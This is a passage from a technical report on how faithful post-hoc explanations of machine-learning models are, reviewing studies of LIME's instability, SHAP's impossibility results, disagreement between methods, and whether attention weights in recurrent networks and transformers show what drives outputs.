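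Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in a simulation. The target had ten features and computed $10x_1-10x_2$, so only the first two features mattered, and they mattered equally. With a neighbourhood width of 1, LIME gave the first feature a weight of about 11.4, the second about −4.1 and the others roughly zero. It found the right features but made the first look nearly three times as important as the second. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg had no principled way to choose the width, and they advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

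They also found that the surrogate's output for the input it explains generally differs from the target's, and that using more perturbations does not remove the difference. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to LIME's default proximity weights and to decision trees, where the theory accounts for some of the odd explanations people had observed.

### Two runs, two explanations

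In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations change with its random choice of perturbations. They trained a collection of 500 decision trees to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones, then used LIME to explain one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 perturbations each time. Each explanation listed five features, but only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and the order of the top two changed between runs.

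They then repeated each explanation 20 times and scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.25 if they share two. Besides the tumour prediction, they explained a neural network's sepsis predictions for two patients. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and the network forecasts it from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements. The last column gives results for their own method, S-LIME.

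| Prediction | Overlap of top five, LIME | Overlap of top five, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 0.18 | 0.78 |

A doctor who ran LIME twice on the second sepsis patient would typically have found one or two features in common. S-LIME is more consistent because, before adding each feature to the list, it tests whether the best candidate beats the runner-up by more than chance would produce. If not, it draws more perturbations. This requires more runs of the target, with a limit of 100,000 perturbations for the sepsis network. When two features matter almost equally, even that many may not be enough to determine which comes first.

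Developers are often tempted to speed up LIME by using fewer perturbations, because running the target model takes up most of the time LIME needs. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that this makes the inconsistency worse.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces the problem on images to LIME's proximity weights. At LIME's default width for images, the overlap between runs was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbations. In the paper's analysis, the squared distance between an image and a perturbation is the number of missing patches, which reduces the weight far more than the cosine distance that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text. For an image with 20 patches, a perturbation that lacks one patch has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and one that lacks ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. LIME removes each patch with a probability of about one half, so only about two perturbations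 in 100,000 lack one patch or none, and almost all the others have negligible weight. The default software also penalises large coefficients in the surrogate, and with so little effective data, this penalty pulls them all towards zero. The R² of these surrogates was also close to zero.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. Surrogate A for "not bad" would come out the same every time, since two words have only four perturbations, but it would still show "bad" as having no effect. Zhou and colleagues themselves doubt that a linear model with a few features can approximate a network like the one for sepsis, even if the linear model is stable.

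### Inputs unlike any real one

The target learned from real reviews and photographs, which don't look like reviews with half their words deleted or photographs with half their patches greyed out. Its outputs on these altered inputs still shape the explanation, but they may be poor evidence of how it treats the inputs it will meet in use.

Tan and colleagues found that LIME's typical perturbation of a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection, was about 70 per cent as far from the original as an image with every value set to zero. Proximity weights are meant to correct for this by favouring nearby perturbations, but they can't do so if the sample contains none.

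The developer also has to decide what replaces a missing patch. If the software paints missing patches black, a patch that was already black does not change, so it gets no weight even if the target relies on it. Grey or blurred patches would give a different explanation. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines such choices for a model that detects floods in radar images and counts them as a source of disagreement within a single method.

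Software that fills in each feature of a table separately may create unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and then have the target predict that person's credit risk. Zhou and colleagues cite research on a related technique, which shuffles one column of a table and measures how much the predictions worsen. The resulting scores can be highly misleading because the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data.

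### Correlated features

One way to avoid impossible cases is to fill the gaps only with values that occur alongside the known ones, but this causes a different problem. Suppose half of loan applicants have both a high income and a degree, and the other half have neither. The target model approves everyone with a high income and ignores the degree. SHAP is used to explain why the target model approved an applicant with both.

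If the software fills in missing values without regard to the known ones, knowing only that she has a degree leaves the chance of approval at 0.5, the average for all applicants. Her income gets +0.5 and her degree 0. If the software takes the correlation into account, the degree alone implies a high income and certain approval, so income and degree get +0.25 each. The second version never runs the target on an applicant who could not exist, but it gives half the credit to a feature the target does not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions agree only when all the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

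Correlation between features can cause such differences, though people sometimes blame them on interactions. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which a feature adds twice its value to the output, with no interaction, and the two versions still describe its effect differently because it is correlated with another feature.

When two features carry nearly the same information, training may produce one model that relies on income and another, equally accurate, that relies on the degree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and rank every feature without ties. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the degree first for the other, so it cannot stay the same unless it leaves the two tied. A bank that retrains its model every month should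 therefore expect the reasons it gives to change, even if its decisions hardly do.

### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods involve so many choices that different methods often explain the same output differently, as Bastings and colleagues found for the word "eastwood". To study how common this is, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four data sets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They ran the sampling-based methods until more samples made little difference, or with far more samples than usual, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the disagreement they found.

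For a network that sorts news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of their 11 highest-scoring words. This is a strict test, because two methods can pick many of the same words but rank them differently. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Methods seem to agree more easily when there are few parts to rank.

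Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found that agreement between explanation methods also depends on the type of network. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average across methods was 0.43 for an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. If there are no ties, 0.11 means that two methods order a random pair of words the same way about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On film reviews from IMDB, LIME's agreement with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, was 0.65 for the older network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, although the two networks were about equally accurate.

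Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When asked how they settled disagreements, participants said in 86 per cent of responses that they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

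Several different rankings may be equally faithful, because each captures only a narrow part of what a network does. Neely and colleagues are therefore right to reject the conclusion that most of the methods must be wrong. Surrogates A and B give "bad" different weights, and each weight is a correct answer to some question about the classifier. Users see the weight but not the question it answers. Agreement between methods doesn't prove them right either, since methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake.

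### What SHAP cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that two mathematical properties of attribution methods cause problems. Defenders of SHAP might argue that properties of this kind distinguish it from the other methods.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the target's output minus the target's average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single blank input. This is much the same as SHAP's local accuracy. A method is linear if, when the target is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which do not have both.

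The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. The class must include models that match the target near the input, whatever the target does there, and that further away follow any of a wide range of simple shapes made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.

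The questions it covers are about what the target would do if one feature changed within some range. An applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help her. A hospital might ask whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone who looks at the scores and answers yes or no, by any rule she likes. Sensitivity is her chance of saying yes when the right answer is yes, and specificity her chance of saying no when it is no, each taken for the model in the class on which she does worst. For every rule,

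$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and someone who always says yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both reach the limit, a sum of 1, without looking at the scores, so using the scores is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

An attribution can fail to show an applicant which way to change a feature, even when the model has only one. In that case, completeness fixes the feature's attribution as the output for this applicant minus the average output. If two models both give an applicant with a credit score of 600 a 50 per cent chance of approval, and both average 30 per cent over all applicants, both explanations give her credit score +0.2. But between 590 and 610, the chance of approval rises with credit score in one model and falls in the other. The attributions can still match because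 the average depends mostly on applicants far from 600.

A score of zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken as a sign that certain admission rules had no effect on the results. That inference does not hold in general. The theorem does not cover the "not bad" example, because a word is either present or absent, but the example shows the same mistake. SHAP gives "bad" a score of 0, yet deleting the word halves the probability.

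This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models that the proof constructs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range, recorded what the network did, and checked whether the scores could have predicted it. Scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. No method did much better than guessing on images, but this is less damaging because the tests changed single pixels, and people rarely use LIME or SHAP to learn about one pixel.

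Despite the theorem, SHAP answers these questions correctly if the target is linear, and the gradient does if the change is small enough. SHAP's scores also still divide the difference between this output and the average among the features. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then running the target on changed inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the target's output cannot change faster than its inputs, and the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5 per cent in ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detection after five runs, so an applicant who wants to know only about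 her credit score needs no attribution method if the lender will let her test different scores.

### Better surrogates

Many researchers accept that LIME has these faults and have tried to fix them. Tan and colleagues changed the sampling in GLIME. One version draws nearby perturbations more often and counts them all equally, whereas LIME draws them from everywhere and gives most of them almost no weight. With unlimited samples, this version would give the same explanation as LIME, but its explanations became stable after 200 to 400 perturbations. Other versions add small random changes to the image instead of removing patches, so there is no need to choose a colour for the missing patches.

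Ten people also rated GLIME's and LIME's explanations from 1 to 5. When the classifier was right, they rated how well each explanation matched their own intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. When it was wrong, they rated how well each explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME scored 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. The first rating measures plausibility and the second measures whether people felt they understood the mistake, so neither shows that GLIME's explanations were more faithful.

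Better sampling does not help with interactions, so *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces the linear surrogate too. Its method, HF-LIME, draws perturbations from a ball around the input and fits a model made of straight pieces, which can change slope at chosen values and include terms for features in combination. Across five data sets, three kinds of target and six neighbourhood widths, HF-LIME's typical error was on average 65 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate.

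The table gives the typical difference between the surrogate's probability and the target's, because a percentage reduction does not show how large the remaining error is. The target was a neural network, and the neighbourhood had LIME's default width.

| Data set | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Breast cancer | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
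| Credit | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Liver disease | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

LIME's errors are so large that its explanations could hardly be worth reading. But a surrogate whose estimate of the probability of a bad loan is typically off by 0.31 is not a close copy of the model either, and most of the improvement over LIME came from the sampling that LEMON already used. Narrower neighbourhoods gave much smaller errors. On the diabetes data, when the model was a collection of decision trees, the narrowest width gave an error of 0.072 for LIME and 0.009 for HF-LIME, but at that width the explanation holds only for patients almost identical to the one being explained. Shrestha and colleagues describe their surrogate as about as readable as a linear one, but they did not test this on anybody, and a list of slopes that change at thresholds is harder to read than a list of words.

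An easier remedy is to tell the user how closely the surrogate fits the model. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which describes a system for the energy sector, calculates R² for each LIME explanation, repeats the explanation ten times to see how much it varies, and averages R² over all the test cases. The average is useful to a developer, but a user making one decision needs the figure for that decision. A label of "36 per cent" would warn a reader not to rely on surrogate A, but surrogate B's label would be close to 100 per cent and would reassure a reader who ought to be worried. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items that researchers should report with such explanations, including how the method handles missing features and which perturbations it used.

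### Why a close match does not prove shared reasons

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* treats high fidelity as a sign that the explanation can be trusted to describe how the target behaves near the input. That is fair if the test inputs are varied enough. But people usually want an explanation to go beyond behaviour and show what the output depended on.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested whether models that make the same predictions rely on the same features. The study used SHAP to rank each model's features and made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of such models across 24 data sets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed when the models were of the same kind, and the disagreements were concentrated between different kinds, such as a linear model and a collection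 of decision trees. A linear surrogate likewise differs in kind from the trees or network it imitates. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about surrogates. The models had to agree only on the label, such as "high risk", not on the probability, so some pairs may have been less alike than a surrogate with a high R² and its target. The rankings came from SHAP, which has the problems described above, although the pattern also appeared with LIME. The result still undermines any fidelity figure that counts only matching labels. A developer can also deliberately deceive people by building a model whose surrogate explanation looks harmless.

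The remedy for unintentional errors is to measure fidelity on inputs that separate the possible reasons for a label, such as film reviews with only the rating changed and others with only the prose changed. If the surrogate matches the target across all such changes, it is right about which parts of the review the label depends on. It may still be wrong about how the classifier gets from those parts to the label, because two programs can compute identical outputs by different steps, and a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. That difference matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network, but not to a defendant who wants to know whether his race affected his score.

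## Do attention weights report what drives the output?

A network uses its attention weights to compute its output, but a word's weight may still be a poor guide to how much the word affected that output. Three papers tested this in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks, which are older than transformers and easier to test. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and keep a running summary, so the vector stored for each word also contains information about the words around it. In the simplest version, one attention step gives each position a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turns the total into a label. Each text has only one set of weights, so researchers don't have to choose between attention maps.

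### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain an output, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They measured importance in two other ways, by the gradient for each word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and by the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, as Neely and colleagues later did. They also ran the comparison on a simpler network that passes each word's vector to the attention step without mixing in anything from other words.

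The table gives the average correlation between attention and each measure for some of their tasks.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Word deletion, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Tweets reporting a drug's side effects | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
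| Questions about news stories | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Across all the tasks, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the recurrent network and from 0.50 to 0.79 for the network without mixing. On negative film reviews, if there are no ties, attention and gradients put a random pair of words in the same order about 72 per cent of the time in the recurrent network and about 84 per cent in the network without mixing.

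Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or word deletion as the truth, and they admit that any threshold for a high enough correlation is subjective. Gradients and word deletion still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. But Neely and colleagues found that explanation methods in general agreed only moderately on a similar network, so low correlations may reflect a problem with all such methods, not just attention. The contrast between the two networks is harder to dismiss, because the same measure agreed much better with attention when the network did not mix the words first.

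### Changing the weights

Jain and Wallace also tested whether weighting the words differently would change the network's output. One film review in their data ends by calling the film a waste of time. The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention map highlighted "waste". When the researchers replaced the attention weights with others that highlighted "was" and kept the rest of the network fixed, the probability was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

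To find such replacements, they searched for weights $\alpha'$ that differed as much as possible from the network's own weights $\alpha$ while leaving the output almost unchanged. For a single replacement and a yes/no label, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |f(\alpha')-f(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

where $f$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no words in common. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37. In every data set, the search found very different weights with nearly the same output for many texts, including texts where one word had originally received most of the weight.

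The exception was hospital records in which the network identified diabetes, where changing the weights usually changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are such strong signs of diabetes that the network must rely on them. They conclude that, at least for recurrent networks, people should not read a heat map of attention weights as showing which words were responsible for an output.

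### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights identified the important vectors among those that the attention step received. This is an easier test than whether the weights identified the important words in the original text. They set a vector's weight to zero, scaled up the remaining weights to add up to 1 again, and reran the final layer. The networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

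In one design, the last attention step weighs whole sentences. For each document, the researchers compared the effect of removing the sentence with the highest weight with that of removing a random one. Removing the top sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and when it did not, the two sentences' weights tended to be close. This is evidence that attention carries some information about importance. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the predicted label. In a further 8 to 12 per cent, only removing the top sentence changed it.

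One reason is repetition. If several sentences in a question mention sport, the network can still output "sports" after any one of them is removed. A sentence can therefore matter even if removing it alone doesn't change the label, so a fair test has to remove several items together. Serrano and Smith did this by removing items from the highest attention weight down until the label changed. If the ranking is good, a few removals should be enough. They compared this with removing items in random order, by the gradient of each weight, and by the weight multiplied by its gradient.

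Ranking items by attention usually changed the label with fewer removals than random order, but often needed more than the gradient rankings. "Is Attention Interpretable?" tested 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences before the last attention step. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. With some networks and rankings, at least half of the documents kept their label until almost all items had been removed, so even a correct list of the items needed to change the label would have been far too long to read. The paper calls attention a noisy predictor of importance. Its tests covered only text classifiers and did not include the kind of attention that transformers use.

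### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but made two objections to the experiments with replaced weights.

One objection is that the network computes attention weights with a component trained together with all the others, and each component depends on how the others work. The weights are therefore not free parameters, and inserting different ones by hand, separately for every text, tests a combination that training might never produce. The other objection is that an explanation does not have to be the only one. An average IMDB review in these data has 179 words, which the network reduces to a single probability. Many sets of 179 weights will give the same result, but the network computed only one of them.

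The second objection is more convincing for some uses of attention weights than for others. A developer looking for something to investigate can use one explanation among several. But a user may take dark shading on "waste" to mean that the model called the review negative because of that word. That causal claim is doubtful if the same network would have given the same output with almost no weight on the word.

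Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed their own tests. They first trained versions of the networks that gave every position the same weight, to check whether the networks needed attention at all. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
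|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Posts, baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the news stories and the sports posts, the network did almost as well without learned attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these two tasks because a network that hardly needs attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains outputs. This is a fair criticism of the earlier experiments, but attention maps from such networks can also mislead users. A network trained on AG News still produces a map with some words darker than others, and users cannot tell from the map that the weights behind the shading make almost no difference to the network's accuracy.

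They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied little on the sentences from film reviews. On the hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the replacement weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

Their most direct evidence that the weights are meaningful comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately, without information about its neighbours. They trained this model to predict each text's label using a fixed set of weights for that text. If the recurrent network's weights were arbitrary, using them should not improve the simpler model's predictions.

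| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from a network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped the simpler model on all four tasks, more than the weights the simpler model had learned for itself. They therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This result doesn't show which words the recurrent network used for a particular output, because a good list of useful words would help the simpler model wherever it came from.

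The last row comes from an experiment that meets the first objection. Instead of inserting weights by hand, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to give the same outputs as the original with different attention weights. For each text, training made the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{difference in outputs}-\lambda\times\text{difference in attention weights}$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the two sets of weights further apart. On IMDB reviews, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001, the second network's weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original's, and its output probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average.

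Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such weights were usually poor guides for the simpler model. On IMDB reviews, it scored 0.700 with them, worse than with equal weights. They take this as a sign that ordinary training finds something meaningful that is hard to fake. But the second network does use its own weights, and it labels reviews as well as the original. If it can do so while giving most of its weight to words that are little use on their own, it must get information about the useful words in some other way. A map of its attention would show the weights correctly but still mislead anyone who wanted to know which words mattered. Developers can also train a model so that its attention map hides a feature the model uses, and researchers have found that such maps misled readers.

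Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. They think their results should worry anyone looking to attention weights for the one faithful account of an output, but do not count against using attention to produce plausible explanations. This is a large concession for a user who has to decide whether to accept an output, because a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong output as easily as a right one.

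### Information that has moved between positions

The second network could work despite its strange weights because a recurrent network spreads information across positions before the attention step. For example, in the review "superb film", the word "superb" might add 3 to the score for "positive" and "film" might add nothing. Without mixing, the first position holds 3 and the second holds 0. If the network mixes the two completely, each position holds 1.5. The table shows the resulting score for two opposite sets of weights.

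| | 0.9 on "superb", 0.1 on "film" | 0.1 on "superb", 0.9 on "film" |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete mixing | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With complete mixing, the weights make no difference to the score. A map with 0.9 on "film" would accurately record what the network did at the attention step, but the score would still depend entirely on "superb". Real networks mix less thoroughly, so their weights usually have some effect.

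Serrano and Smith tested the idea by varying how far information could travel before the attention step. In one version, each word's vector could take in only the two words on either side. The label changed after far fewer removals than in the recurrent version, which suggests that the recurrent network had spread the evidence over many positions. When the words did not mix at all, the label changed even sooner, and ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. This fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found without mixing.

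Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried to counter the effect of mixing on attention maps by changing the model. Their networks learn an extra score for each word in the vocabulary, the same wherever the word occurs, and multiply it by the attention weight when combining the vectors. To test the result, they deleted the top-ranked word from the text itself and counted how often the predicted label changed, averaging over five data sets and five kinds of network, including BERT.

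With one common form of attention, deleting the word with the highest attention weight changed the label in 8.4 per cent of texts before the repair and 7.3 per cent after the simplest version of it. When words were ranked by attention multiplied by its gradient, the figure rose from 11.7 to 14.0 per cent. This version of the repair therefore improved the gradient-weighted ranking but made the plain attention ranking slightly worse, so a developer who adopted it and kept displaying unprocessed weights would have gained nothing.

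### Large weights on short vectors

A weight can mislead even if no information has moved. A word's contribution to the total is its weight multiplied by its value vector. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives a product of length 0.5, while a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives 0.09. The map would show the second word nine times as strongly as the first, although the first adds more than five times as much to the total. Many heads in language models also give heavy weights to the first token, which is another reason not to equate a high weight with importance.

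A value vector's effect can also depend on its direction, because later layers may respond strongly to some directions and not to others. A word could therefore have a large weight and a long value vector and still have no effect on the label.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how these explanations differ in a small transformer. It has one attention layer, possibly with several heads, followed by a linear final layer. It labels a text positive if its output is above zero. With one head, the output is

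$$f(x)=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(W v_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of the word at position $t$, $v_t$ is its value vector, and $W$ is the final layer, which turns the vector into a single number. The word therefore contributes $\alpha_t$ times $Wv_t$. An attention map shows only $\alpha_t$ and leaves out $Wv_t$.

Let $e_t$ be the vector that represents the word before the attention step. Lopardo and colleagues proved that the gradient for this vector is

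$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W\Bigl(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Bigr)W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the learned tables that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query of the extra token from which the model computes its label, and $d$ is the length of a key. The two terms in the square brackets correspond to two effects of changing a word. Its value changes, and its key also changes, so the word gains or loses weight relative to the others. The change in weight matters only if the word's value differs from the weighted average of all the values. The whole expression is multiplied by $\alpha_t$, which helps to explain why attention often agrees partly with gradients.

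For LIME, they obtained an approximation. The software replaces removed words with a placeholder, and with enough perturbations the score for a word that occurs once comes close to

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,Wv_t-\alpha^{\circ}_t\,Wv^{\circ}_t\right)$$

where the circle marks the weight and value of a placeholder in the same position. LIME's score is thus roughly one and a half times the difference between what the word contributes and what the placeholder would contribute. If the later layer ignores the word's value, so that $Wv_t=0$, the word's own part of the score disappears, however large its attention weight.

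In the earlier three-word example, if the placeholder contributes nothing, the formula gives scores of about +3.0 for "superb", −0.7 for "slow" and 0 for "the". These scores are only illustrative because the formula is meant for long texts, but they include positive and negative signs, which the attention map lacked.

Lopardo and colleagues also give a real example, in which a trained model of this kind classified the sentiment of a text. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether they averaged the weights across heads or took the largest. Neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranked it first. All the methods gave a high score to "questionable", but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that it counted against a positive label.

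They conclude that gradients and LIME can reveal more than attention weights alone. Their result is strong for this model, which suits attention in one respect because no earlier layer has mixed the words. The model also suits LIME, because its output is a sum of one contribution per word. Although the words affect one another's weights, a linear surrogate can represent this much more closely than it could the "not bad" classifier. The proof for LIME assumes a long text with no repeated words, though the approximation also worked well on ordinary reviews that had them. With more layers, both the words and the approximation errors would mix, and the formulas might no longer hold.

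### Tests on transformers

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared attention with other methods on full-sized BERT text classifiers. They used each method to rank the words in each text, masked the top 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and combined the resulting falls in the probability of the original label into one score. A higher score means the ranking found words that mattered more. The attention ranking used the weights from the classification token, averaged over all layers and heads.

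| Ranking | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention multiplied by positive gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention was clearly better than chance on all three data sets, but clearly worse than both alternatives. This matches the results for recurrent networks, where attention carried some information about importance but rankings that used gradients carried more. Multiplying attention by gradients required only one extra backward calculation through the network, far less computation than SHAP.

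Processed attention also has an advantage over simpler attention maps in tests on vision transformers, which classify images. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that attention rollout loses useful information by averaging the heads. Their method follows each head through the layers separately and keeps only weights well above that head's average. It then combines the heads, giving more influence to those with the strongest responses. A second version multiplies the weights by their gradients first, so that the map depends on the label.

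They used a deletion test like Chefer and colleagues', removing the highest-ranked pixels first. They measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where a smaller area is better.

| Map | Photographs of Mexican buildings | Scenes with several objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.345 | 0.324 |
| Filtered attention | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Filtered attention with gradients | 0.282 | 0.321 |
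| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.324 |

AttnLRP passes the label's score backwards through the whole network, and Grad-CAM builds a heat map from gradients. On the building images, filtering helped a little and gradients helped more. On the scene images, the test hardly separated the six maps, which all scored between 0.312 and 0.325 with a standard deviation across images of about 0.06. Ayyar and colleagues were testing their own method, and no independent experiment in this report confirms its lead.

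Ayyar and colleagues also compared the maps with records of where people looked while identifying a building's style. The version with gradients had an average correlation of 0.49 with people's gaze, compared with 0.41 for rollout. They regard this as a merit because they want maps that make sense to people. The higher correlation is evidence that the maps are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the model.

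### Doubts about the tests

A deletion test has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can reverse the result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a test on maps of silicon wafers, in which each pixel marks a working chip, a faulty chip or the area outside the wafer. The researchers trained four kinds of network to recognise patterns of faults, then explained the vision transformer with attention rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM. They ran the deletion test twice on 198 maps, first setting the deleted pixels to zero, the background value, and then blurring them instead. Lower figures are again better.

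| Network and map | Deleted pixels set to zero | Deleted pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

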